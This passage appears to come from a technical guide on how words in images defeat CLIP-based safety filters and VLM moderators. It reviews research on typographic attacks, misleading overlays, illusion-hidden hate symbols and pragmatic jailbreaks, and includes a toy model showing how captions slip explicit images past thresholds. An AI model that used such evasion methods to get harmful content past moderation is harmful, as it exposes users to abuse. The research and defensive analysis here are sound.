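The random sample rules out the dataset's smaller size as the reason for the improvement. Removing images with text nearly eliminated the effect of the misleading word and made the encoder slightly better on ordinary images. Blurring the text helped much less, possibly because it leaves any words the detector missed, whereas the filter discards the entire image if the detector finds even one word.

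With a larger encoder, removing these images raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.3 points, but it raised accuracy on pictures containing a misleading word from 41.5% to 74.6%. A developer who cares only about ordinary accuracy may therefore see little reason to remove such images from a large model's training data, even though keeping them makes the model much easier to mislead.

Removing every image with text has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder will overlook words that belong to the picture, such as the title on a book, and they recommend a separate text reader for those. Removing these images also leaves less training data. Lin and colleagues trained an encoder on 107 million LAION pairs in which their software had found no text, and it reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI had used nearly four times as many pairs,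 so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the lack of text.

All three papers date from 2023, and their measurements apply to the collections and encoders of that time. Someone choosing an encoder now should ask its developer whether a CLIP-type model was used to select the training pairs, and whether anyone masked or removed text in the images before scoring them.

### The data loop

CLIP-based filtering can create a feedback loop. An encoder that responds to text gives high scores to pairs in which the image displays its caption. More of these pairs pass the cut-off, so they make up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original web data. A new encoder trained on the filtered data is therefore trained more on matching words, and if developers use it to filter the next collection, it may give such pairs even higher scores.

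Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 image-caption pairs on the web have the caption written in the image. If 20% of these pairs and 7.5% of the others pass the cut-off, the filter keeps 40 pairs with the caption in the image and 60 without it. The share of pairs with the caption in the image doubles from 20% to 40%. These pass rates are invented, but they give an overall pass rate of 10%, the same as LAION's filter.

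The experiments by Lin and colleagues support the separate steps of the loop, but there is less evidence that one full pass through it makes the next encoder worse. The researchers made images of single words on plain backgrounds and used each encoder to measure the similarity between an image and the same word as text. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B, which suggests that the newer model is better at recognizing written words. The average was 0.163 for the researchers' own encoder, which was trained on images without text.

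However, LAION-2B is also about five times larger than OpenAI's training set, and typical similarity scores can differ between models for reasons unrelated to reading. An encoder trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs scored 0.338, also above OpenAI's, so an encoder can learn to read from ordinary web data without a CLIP filter.

In the test used by Cao and colleagues, misleading words lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for OpenAI's CLIP (36.7 points) and a model trained on LAION data (37.6 points). A cleaner test of the loop would train two encoders on equally large samples from the same web pages, with only one sample filtered by CLIP, and compare how easily words mislead them. Until there is such evidence, the loop is a plausible reason to test a new encoder, but deployers shouldn't assume that every generation reads more than the last.

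### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The most serious known failure of LAION's cleaning was in removing illegal images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that LAION-5B included known child sexual abuse material. The investigation, led by David Thiel, identified 1,008 links that led, or probably led, to such material. Developers had already used parts of the collection to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

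Because Thiel had checked only part of the collection, SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) inferred that it probably contained thousands more such images. According to Fortune (2023), the Observatory urged anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them.

LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION searched for the illegal images using hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or a web address. Identical files produce identical hashes, so an organisation can check an image against a list of known abuse images without anyone looking at it. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more.

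LAION (2024) found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and removed them all. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, and says this disproves the estimates of many thousands. But the lists contained only material already known to the organisations that supplied them, so unreported images would not match and the true total remains unknown.

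Nobody has shown that text in the images caused these failures, and the scores from LAION's NSFW detector suggest a different explanation. The detector rates each image from 0 to 1, and most of the matching images scored above 0.99. Text that hid an image from this detector would have lowered its score. The detector had rated these images as unsafe, but LAION used its scores only to tag images, and the separate filter for illegal material failed to remove them.

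For the new release, LAION also used those scores to remove images. The "research" version leaves out pairs that score above 0.95 if their text also contains suspicious keywords recommended by child-protection organisations. This removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the original. The "research-safe" version leaves out every pair that scores above 0.45, which removed about 176 million pairs in total, or 3%.

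Removing so many other pairs also protects the people in the illegal images. If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links, anyone with the old collection could have identified those links by comparing the two versions. Those links are now hidden among millions of other removed links, and people who still hold the old collection can safely use the same comparison to clean their copies.

LAION concluded that automated filters alone can't reliably keep such material out of a web-scale dataset, and it recommends that dataset builders obtain hash lists from expert organisations. Those lists can't identify new images, so builders also need a classifier and a rule for handling the images it flags.

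## Recognising the first failure: words that overrule the picture

Words in an image can make a CLIP filter miss harmful images or block harmless ones, because the filter scores the scene and the words together in one embedding.

### A toy model of the score

Suppose an image's embedding has two parts, a direction p for the picture and a direction t for the text on it. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The encoder adds them, with a weight w on the text, and scales the sum back to length 1:

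u = (p + w·t) / √(1 + w²)

The denominator is the length of the sum, by Pythagoras' theorem. Now take a concept on the filter's list, with embedding c. If the picture's similarity to it is a and the text's similarity to it is b, the whole image scores

cos(u, c) = (a + w·b) / √(1 + w²)

Without text, w is 0 and the score is a. At w = 1 the text counts as much as the picture, and as w grows further the score approaches b.

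With a threshold of 0.22, the highest that Rando and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's checker, the filter would flag an explicit photograph whose similarity to a sexual concept is 0.24. Adding an unrelated caption (b = 0.05) with w = 1 would lower the score to 0.29 / 1.414 = 0.205, and the filter would allow the photograph. A lipstick advertisement might have a similarity of only 0.12 to the same concept, but printing the shade name "nude" across the picture (b = 0.30) would raise its score to 0.42 / 1.414 = 0.297, and the filter would block it.

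| Text weight w | Explicit photograph, unrelated caption | Lipstick advertisement, "nude" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 (flagged) | 0.120 (passes) |
| 0.25 | 0.245 (flagged) | 0.189 (passes) |
| 0.5 | 0.237 (flagged) | 0.241 (flagged) |
| 1 | 0.205 (passes) | 0.297 (flagged) |
| 2 | 0.152 (passes) | 0.322 (flagged) |

The photograph starts much closer to the threshold than the advertisement, yet its text needs twice the weight to move it across (0.78 against 0.39). The word "nude" adds a lot to the advertisement's score, but the unrelated caption adds almost nothing to the photograph's and lowers it only by taking up room in an embedding of fixed length, which leaves less for the picture. In this model, the filter wrongly blocks a harmless image only if the words resemble the blocked concept, but it can miss a harmful image with any words that are far enough from that concept.

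What counts as far enough depends on the numbers, which are invented. The 0.30 is realistic, since it is close to the 0.317 that Lin and colleagues measured for single words. No similar measurement supports the 0.05, and at w = 1 any caption with a similarity above 0.071 would leave the photograph flagged.

The model also simplifies the encoder. Adding the two parts is reasonable because the encoder's output is a sum of contributions from its layers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, that some attention heads deal mostly with written words and others mostly with objects. But many heads fit neither group, so the right angle between the picture and text directions is an idealisation. If the two directions have a similarity of r, the denominator becomes √(1 + w² + 2wr). With r = 0.5 and w = 1, the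 photograph scores 0.167 and the advertisement 0.242. The filter still misses the harmful photograph and blocks the harmless advertisement, though the photograph's score is now further from the threshold and the advertisement's is closer to it.

A single weight w represents everything that affects the text's influence, such as its size, its legibility and the encoder's training. The model has only one concept, whereas Stable Diffusion's checker has 17, each with its own threshold. Text has to bring an explicit photograph below all 17 thresholds to hide it, but only has to lift the advertisement above one to block it.

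### Sticky notes on household objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measured how often written words overrule the picture in real photographs. Nine people with nine different smartphones photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each with a sticky note beside it. Each note had an unrelated English word handwritten on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The collection has 1,162 images, with 660 different objects and 206 words.

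For comparison, the researchers made two edited copies of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced it with the same word in a standard printed font, in the original ink colour. All three versions show the same scene, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from the writing.

The test covered 99 encoders, including many versions of CLIP. For each encoder there were two possible labels, the object and the written word, and the prediction was the label with the higher cosine similarity to the image. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and printed words by 36.

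Encoders vary widely around this average. In the full results of the preprint *SCAM* (2025), the handwritten word changed the accuracy of thirteen encoders by less than two points. All thirteen were trained on small samples of data and had probably not learned to recognise written words. Even with the writing painted over, they chose the right object in only 73% to 91% of cases. The other 86 encoders lost about 30 points on average.

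| Encoder | Training data | Writing removed | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's encoders scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so they chose the written word more often than the object. The first row matters most to deployers because Stable Diffusion's checker runs on that version of CLIP. An encoder can score 99% on clean photographs and still have this weakness, so ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal it.

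#### What makes an encoder more susceptible

SigLIP encoders learn to match images with captions, as CLIP does, but use a different loss function. They did better than CLIP even when both were trained on the same data, averaging 75.8% against 69.0% on the handwritten words. Encoder size made no clear difference. Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches were generally more susceptible, possibly because smaller patches preserve more of the shape of the letters. Accuracy also fell as the sticky notes got larger, which corresponds to a higher w in the toy model.

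Encoders trained on data selected with CLIP scored lower on the handwritten words, which bears on the feedback loop described in the previous section. The OpenCLIP team had trained ViT-B/16 encoders on different selections from CommonPool, the pool of web image-text pairs behind the DataComp competition. The encoder trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7%, while the one trained on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. Selecting pairs by LAION's rules, which include a minimum CLIP score, gave 79.2%, and DataComp's own selection, which also uses CLIP scores, gave 80.1%. Three selections based on other features, such as overlap with ImageNet's categories, gave between 90% and 92%, so a smaller training set alone doesn't explain the drop. The preprint lists a similar gap for the larger ViT-L/14, with 74.7% for the unfiltered pool and 57.6% for the pairs selected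 by CLIP.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that filtering training data by CLIP score appears to pass the weakness on to the encoder trained on it. This is close to a direct test of one round of this process, though the selected pairs may also have produced a more capable encoder that reads text better for that reason. Each generation isn't necessarily worse than the last, since OpenAI's own encoders did worse than the LAION ones, even though LAION had used OpenAI's CLIP to choose its data.

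#### Printed words as a stand-in for handwriting

Printed and handwritten words mostly misled the encoders on the same images. Among encoders with more than 90% accuracy on the clean photographs, the handwritten word misled them on an average of 359 images and the printed word on 495, with 341 images in common. In 97% of cases where the printed word failed to mislead an encoder, the handwritten word also failed. Adding printed words by software is therefore a reasonable substitute for photographing notes, and for these encoders it is the stricter test. The collection covers only English words on one kind of note, so this may not hold for other scripts or for text that is part of the scene.

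### Models that answer in words

A VLM could in principle treat a word as only a label on a note and describe the object anyway. Westerhoff and colleagues gave eleven VLMs the same photographs and asked whether each showed the object or the thing named by the handwritten word. The handwritten words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8.2. The smaller open models did much worse, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA falling from 97.5% to 58.4%.

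All the LLaVA models the researchers tested use a higher-resolution version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which scored only 33.9% by itself. The researchers suggest that VLMs get the weakness from their encoders and that a larger language model can partly make up for it. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA supports the idea that a larger model helps, since it scored 84.9% with the same encoder.

The evidence that VLMs inherit this failure from their encoders is weaker. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder that lost only 25 points to handwritten words, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new model scored 45.5% on the handwritten words, against 54.7% for the ordinary version, and was also worse on clean photographs. They used one small language model and didn't tune the training, so a better-integrated encoder might still help. But a deployer can't assume that a VLM is safe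 just because its encoder did well when tested alone. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the prompt didn't help either.

The meaning of the words seems to mislead VLMs more than the space they cover. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending these models, reports an experiment in which two VLMs answered questions about 600 images. Their average accuracy fell from 88.9% to 57.1% when misleading text was added to the images. Removing the text or changing its meaning, for instance by substituting meaningless characters, brought accuracy back to 86.6%.

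### From object names to moderation

Nearly all these tests require a model to name an object, whereas a safety filter compares a score with a fixed threshold. When an encoder chooses between "clock" and "taxi", both scores have the same denominator, √(1 + w²), which cancels out, so text that resembles both labels equally can't change which one scores higher. With a fixed threshold, the denominator doesn't cancel, so text that resembles nothing on the filter's list can still lower the score. SCAM's test can't detect this effect because it compares two labels.

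For the same reason, the designs described earlier may fail differently. Q16 compares an image with two prompts, so in the toy model an unrelated caption changes its classification only if the caption is closer to one prompt than the other. Stable Diffusion's checker uses fixed thresholds, so it is exposed to both effects. A linear probe is in between, because text that takes up room shrinks the picture's contribution but doesn't change the probe's constant term. These predictions come from a simple model, and there seems to be no published test of them.

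SCAM also differs from a safety filter in that the written word is always one of its two possible answers. A filter has no entry for "honey" or "zebra", so it can't return those words. SCAM's words do include "gun", "grenade" and "knife", which might trigger a violence filter, but they appear beside objects such as lamps, plants and bottles. The collection contains no sexual, violent or hateful scenes, so it can't measure how often a word hides such a scene from a filter.

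Filters also start from a lower baseline. Most encoders were almost perfect on SCAM's clean photographs. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project in which volunteers looked for harmful output from image generators, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe. Many of those images fell outside the sexual concepts that the checker covers. An operator therefore can't estimate the effect of text on a filter by subtracting 26 points from its recall.

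#### Tests on moderation systems

Researchers have known about this gap for some time. Concern about CLIP-based detectors of hateful content inspired *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), but its experiments used only ImageNet images and categories. Researchers who did test safety filters mostly changed pixels. Qu and colleagues used noise, and so did *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025). In the latter, an attack with full access to LAION's NSFW detector reduced the detector's accuracy on unsafe images to zero. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial moderation services with changes in blur, noise and colour but no added text. Fixed colour changes alone reversed between 1% and 44% of the services' flags on pornographic images.

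One exception is *HateProof* (2023), which added a friendly word to hateful memes. It tested detectors that extract and analyse a meme's text, so its results are weak evidence about a CLIP filter that has no separate text reader.

The closest recent evidence about a moderation-like judgement comes from Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*. They asked VLMs whether images were real photographs or AI-generated, then added text to the images and asked again. Two random words served as a control for the effect of covering part of the picture. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed on a set of 2,500 images.

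| Text added | GPT-5.4, real to fake | GPT-5.4, fake to real | Claude Sonnet 5, real to fake | Claude Sonnet 5, fake to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| The wrong verdict | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| The most effective of four overlays | 79.5% | 57.8% | 97.4% | 40.2% |

These models are newer than those in SCAM, but the words affected them far more than handwritten notes had affected GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably largely because the task was harder. A lamp is easy to recognise, but without any added text GPT-5.4 identified only 48.7% of the generated images and Claude Sonnet 5 only 41.8%. When a model can't tell much from the picture, a written claim can more easily change its answer.

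Larger models weren't safer here either. When Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, one of the two larger versions was the most susceptible in seven of ten settings. In SCAM, by contrast, a larger language model had generally helped. Letting a model reason before answering also raised the attacks' success rate in 42 of 48 comparisons.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) found a similar contrast with videos. Misleading on-screen text led Gemini 3.7 Flash to the intended wrong answer on 2.6% of simple visual questions. On WorldSense, a harder multiple-choice test that requires reasoning about sound and images together, the figure was 56.7%, compared with 9.5% without interference. In a moderation test that used added speech instead of on-screen text, describing a harmful video as safe reduced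 the detection of harmful content by about 18 percentage points.

Moderation is more like the harder tasks than like naming a lamp, especially for hate, where filters perform poorly and people often disagree. Text may therefore matter more to a moderation system than SCAM suggests. But these experiments used VLMs, which can treat a written claim as evidence or even as an instruction, while a CLIP filter only compares embeddings. The evidence supports the direction of the effect for a CLIP filter, but operators can't use the percentages to estimate its size.

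#### False blocks

Better evidence that words can push a CLIP score over a fixed threshold comes from a household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu tested. The robot normally took its labels from an object detector, but CLIP replaced the label whenever its similarity score for the target object exceeded a set value. A sticker with the target's name was often enough to raise the score past that value. As with the lipstick advertisement, a printed name raised the score of something that didn't match the concept. In a filter, the same error would block an acceptable image.

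Someone could also cause such errors on purpose, for example to make a rival's service reject its own customers. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made harmless images trigger four multimodal safety models with a success rate of up to 84%. They used faint pixel changes computed from the models' weights rather than words.

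## Recognising the second failure: harm carried by the words

Sometimes the harm in an image comes from its words, and the picture shows nothing that a moderator would remove. An image may display a slur openly, or it may pair a harmless photograph with a harmless sentence so that together they insult someone. The buildings, trees and people in a scene may also form the outline of a word or symbol that viewers notice when they step back. CLIP's ability to read helps a filter somewhat with openly displayed words, but very little with the other two cases.

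### Readable offensive words

Early image generators garbled most of the text they drew, but newer ones can print a legible slur or sexual insult on a sign or a T-shirt. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) tested whether common detectors catch such words. For their benchmark, ToxicBench, they took 218 descriptions of harmless scenes that include a printed word, such as a little panda holding a sign, and inserted offensive English words. Five generators then drew the images.

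The researchers ran MultiHeaded and Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the resulting images. They also tried a pipeline in which OCR (optical character recognition) software extracts the words from each image and a text classifier, Detoxify, rates how offensive they are. The table shows the share of images each detector flagged.

| Generator | MultiHeaded | Safety checker | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
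| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

FLUX is the best of the five generators at drawing text, which probably explains why every detector did best on its images. Some of the images from weaker generators that the detectors passed may contain only a word too garbled to offend anyone, so the low figures in the last rows may overstate how much harm the detectors missed.

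#### Why a scene filter catches any words

The safety checker flagged between a quarter and a half of these images, although nobody designed it to read. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which associates image content with text. A printed sexual word raises the image's similarity to the concepts on the checker's list, as "nude" did for the lipstick advertisement. The same calculation produced that mistaken flag and these correct ones, so an operator can't separate them by adjusting the threshold, and an encoder that ignored text would remove both kinds of flag.

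CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because MultiHeaded also runs on CLIP and caught at most 16%. The filters may differ because the checker compares the image with the embeddings of words, whereas MultiHeaded learned its categories from labelled pictures, which did little to train it to respond to print.

#### Why OCR misses misspelt words

The text pipeline depends on getting the letters right. If the generator draws one letter badly, or the OCR software misreads one, Detoxify receives a string it may never have seen and gives it a low score, even though a person would still recognise the word. Kumar and colleagues show images from Stable Diffusion 3 in which the word is readable to a person but the extracted text scored below 0.1 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

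Small error rates add up over a word. If the software reads each letter correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it reads a whole seven-letter word correctly about 81% of the time (0.97⁷). Clean digital captions should produce fewer errors, and handwriting or stylised lettering should produce more.

The pipeline's results also depend on how Kumar and colleagues chose the words. They started with 2,954 entries from two public lists of slurs and kept only the 437 that Detoxify scored above 0.9. Detoxify would have caught every one of these if given the correct spelling, so the misses in the table come from drawing or reading errors. The other 85% of entries didn't reach that score. Many may be mild or ambiguous, but the pipeline would probably do worse on the full range of offensive words that people use.

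Some expressions are offensive only in context. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease on a hospital poster but can be a sexual remark about Asian people beside a picture of them. No text classifier they explored flagged it. The detection table has no column for false blocks, so it doesn't show how often the checker or the pipeline would flag a sign with a harmless word.

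#### Stopping the words at the generator

Companies that run an image generator can also try to prevent it from drawing the words. Kumar and colleagues retrained the CLIP text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 to treat a prompt containing an offensive word as if it contained a similar-looking harmless word instead. They tested the result on 100 offensive words that they had left out of training.

Whether this worked depends on the measure. One measure counts how many letters would have to change to turn the closest stretch of text in the image into the requested word. It rose by 2.05 for offensive words and by only 0.75 for harmless ones, as intended. But the score for overlap between requested and drawn letters fell more for harmless words (from 90 to 60) than for offensive ones (from 92.6 to 69.1). Safe-CLIP, the safer encoder described earlier, also damaged both harmless and offensive text.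 A generator modified in either way would still need a check on its output.

### Harmless parts that are harmful together

A photograph of a skunk is harmless, and so is the sentence "You smell like this", but together they are an insult. The same sentence is a compliment if the photograph shows a rose. Many hateful memes combine a harmless image with harmless text in this way, with a group of people in place of "you".

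Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, tested how image generators and filters handle such combinations. "Pragmatic" is a linguistics term for meaning that depends on context. The researchers used GPT-4 to write descriptions of scenes containing a written sentence. After discarding those in which the scene or the sentence was unsafe alone, they kept 1,400. Of these, 500 concerned hate, 400 physical harm, 300 fraud and 200 pornography.

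Nine generators drew images from the descriptions, and GPT-4o judged whether each image was unsafe. The unsafe share ranged from 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion designed to avoid harmful output, to 69.1% for OpenDalle. For DALL·E 3 it was 68.2%, counting only the images that had passed OpenAI's own checks. Generators that were better at drawing text generally produced more unsafe images, but the text didn't have to be perfect for an image to be unsafe. OCR software found the complete sentence in only 8.6% of DALL·E 3's images, so a pipeline that depends on exact wording would rarely have had the wording it needed.

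Such combinations also occur on the ordinary web. Liu and colleagues looked at 1,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-400M and found that 1.6% of the images were harmful only through the combination of picture and text, while in 2.6% the picture itself was unsafe. The 1.6% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 16 images.

#### How the filters did

The researchers ran three filters on 9,800 images from the seven open generators: Q16, MultiHeaded and an NSFW detector that doesn't use CLIP. The table gives the share of images each filter classified correctly. For comparison, the second column shows the score a filter would get by approving everything or by blocking everything, whichever is higher.

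| Type of harm | Approve all or block all | Q16 | MultiHeaded | NSFW detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 59.9% | 65.0% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Physical harm | 57.5% | 60.9% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Fraud | 59.7% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 55.6% |
| Pornography | 62.2% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% |

Q16 did best on hate, where it was five points better than approving every image. On physical harm, blocking every image would have produced more correct decisions than either of the other two filters.

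These scores somewhat understate the filters' performance because they are measured against GPT-4o's labels, which are unreliable. On 482 images that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only 74.3% of the time, so a filter that always matched the human labels would have scored only about 74%. Q16's 65% on hate looks less poor by that standard, but the other results remain close to what a filter could achieve without looking at the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels were less reliable than GPT-4o's, matching the researchers' on 53.9% of the same images.

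Checking the prompts before generation didn't work either. Liu and colleagues mixed the 1,400 unsafe descriptions with 5,600 safe variations, so a filter that approved everything would be right 80% of the time. Word lists, OpenAI's text moderation service and several language models scored between 72.8% and 80.3%. Language models given carefully worded instructions and worked examples did no better, and a detector trained on this kind of prompt scored 80.0%.

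#### Why separate checks fail

Consider four memes that combine two pictures with two captions.

| | "You smell like this" | "You smell nothing like this" |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | insult | compliment |
| Rose | compliment | insult |

Suppose a system gives each picture a score and each caption a score, adds the two, and flags the meme if the total exceeds a threshold T. To catch both insults, it needs

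skunk + "like this" > T  and  rose + "nothing like this" > T

so the four scores must add up to more than 2T. To let both compliments through, it needs

skunk + "nothing like this" ≤ T  and  rose + "like this" ≤ T

so the same four scores must add up to no more than 2T. No set of scores can satisfy both conditions. Flagging a meme whenever either part looks bad by itself doesn't help, because each picture and each caption also appears in a compliment.

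A CLIP filter processes the picture and caption together, but it may still have this problem. In the toy model, a linear probe's score is the sum of a contribution from the picture, a contribution from the text and a constant. If the captions all have the same weight, the contradiction above also applies to the probe and to Q16, whose rule has the same form. Real encoders process the picture and text together through many layers, so their embeddings can capture some combinations that a simple sum would miss. The toy model therefore only suggests why this kind of harm would be hard for a probe to detect.

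#### What CLIP-based meme classifiers do

Researchers studying hateful memes avoid the problem by using classifiers that combine the picture and the text before reaching a result. Much of this work uses the dataset from Facebook's 2020 Hateful Memes Challenge. It includes "confounders", which are harmless versions of hateful memes with only the picture or only the text changed, so that a classifier can't succeed by using the picture or the text alone.

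In Hate-CLIPper, which Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, built for this dataset, CLIP's image encoder embeds the meme and its text encoder embeds the meme's words. Small trainable layers adjust both embeddings to 1,024 entries each, while CLIP itself stays unchanged. The classifier then multiplies entries of one embedding by entries of the other:

Rᵢⱼ = pᵢ · qⱼ

where p is the adjusted image embedding and q the adjusted text embedding. Multiplying every entry by every other gives about a million products. A cheaper version keeps only the 1,024 products in which i = j. A small neural network turns the products into a verdict.

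The skunk example shows why multiplication helps. If the picture scores 1 for the skunk and −1 for the rose, and the caption scores 1 for "like this" and −1 for "nothing like this", the product is 1 for both insults and −1 for both compliments. A threshold of 0 then separates them.

The table gives each method's AUC on the challenge dataset (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
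| Picture only, better of two baselines | 0.577 |
| Text only | 0.690 |
| Average of separate picture and text scores | 0.693 |
| CLIP embeddings placed side by side, best version | 0.838 |
| Hate-CLIPper, best version | 0.858 |
| People | 0.827 |

Averaging separate scores was barely better than using the text alone. Some of the improvement further down the table comes from CLIP, since the first three rows use older models. The benefit of multiplying depends on the size of the network that follows. With one layer before the output, Hate-CLIPper scored 0.855 and the side-by-side version 0.799. With more layers, the side-by-side version learned most of the interactions itself, and the gap shrank to about 0.02.

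Later classifiers combine the two parts in different ways. *Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2023) also converts the image into a representation that CLIP's text encoder can process like a word. *MemeCLIP* (2024) adds small trainable layers designed to avoid overfitting, which is a risk because labelled meme collections are small. Using CLIP doesn't guarantee a good result. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.49 for a basic CLIP model on the Hateful Memes dataset, which is no better than guessing, and 0.66 for an improved version. Even the improved score is below the text-only result in the table.

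An operator using such a classifier has to supply the meme's text separately. The challenge dataset includes a transcript of each meme, but a live service would have to extract the text with OCR, which makes the reading errors described above. The classifier would also need labelled examples of the memes that the service's users post, since new jokes and targets appear constantly.

More recent work mostly gives the whole meme to a VLM. For example, *Beyond Hate* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 and two open models on the picture and text together. This allows a model to use background knowledge about the people and events in a meme. However, according to *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), training a model to explain and classify memes at the same time can make it less accurate than training it only to classify them. The paper's method teaches background knowledge first and classification afterwards.

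### Words and symbols formed by the scene

The people and objects in an image can also form a word or symbol. In a well-known AI-generated street scene, a crowd's clothes form the word "OBEY", which becomes clearer when the viewer steps back or shrinks the picture. People have used the same kind of illusion to spread neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. Someone scrolling past may see the symbol immediately, while a filter classifies the image as an ordinary street or landscape.

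Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, assembled 1,571 AI-generated illusions containing 62 hateful messages, of which 23 were slurs or phrases and 39 were pictures of symbols. Three members of the team checked every image. They could see the message at once in 1,031 images but needed help, such as a blurred or smaller copy, for the other 540. They knew which messages to look for, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer.

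The table compares how often each system flagged the message on a plain background and inside an illusion. For the last column, Qu and colleagues used harmless illusions that contained digits.

| System | Slurs, plain | Slurs, illusion | Symbols, plain | Symbols, illusion | Digits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% | 2% |
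| Microsoft, multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Microsoft, image service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 2.3% | 100.0% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% | 0% |

Q16 kept the highest detection rate on the illusions, but it also flagged 17% of those containing only digits. Its detection rates of 20.9% and 24.5% are not much higher than that, so many of its correct flags may have had little to do with the hateful message.

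The four commercial services caught almost none of the illusions, but they also missed most of the plain messages, so the illusion isn't their main problem. OpenAI's service has no category for hateful images, so the researchers used its general unsafe score instead. The tests on plain messages are small; Q16's 69.6%, for instance, is 16 of 23 images.

Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 15 of the 23 plain slurs and phrases, even though its 17 concepts all concern sex or nudity. Some of the phrases contain sexual swear words, and CLIP may associate others with the listed concepts, much as it linked "meow" to Siamese cats. This accidental protection disappeared when the scene itself formed the letters.

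GPT-4o's perfect score on the plain messages means little, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to choose them. Its fall to about 3% is still striking, and none of the other eight VLMs scored above about 5% with simple questions. Telling the models to examine the image step by step and imagine it blurred and shrunk raised the best results to 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols. Both results came from LLaVA-Next, an open model that also flagged 9% of the harmless illusions.

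The VLMs also missed hidden digits, so unfamiliarity with hate symbols doesn't explain their failure. When Qu and colleagues asked them to describe what was hidden in the digit illusions, the best model, Gemini 2, named the digit only 9.5% of the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) reports similar failures among 11 VLMs, including the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without help, none could name more than 5.4% of the words or objects hidden in 112 harmless illusions. Models released in 2026 may do better, but operators should test them before relying on them.

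#### What CLIP's embeddings contain

Q16, the safety checker and several of the open VLMs all use CLIP's image encoder, so Qu and colleagues looked for the cause there. When they plotted the illusions' embeddings so that similar ones appeared close together, images of the same scene formed clusters regardless of their message. The embeddings were also closer to a written description of the scene than to the words of the message. Maps of the encoder's attention were consistent with this. For an illusion of a damaged street containing a misogynistic symbol, the maps highlighted the right areas for "truck" and "red bricks" but not for the symbol.

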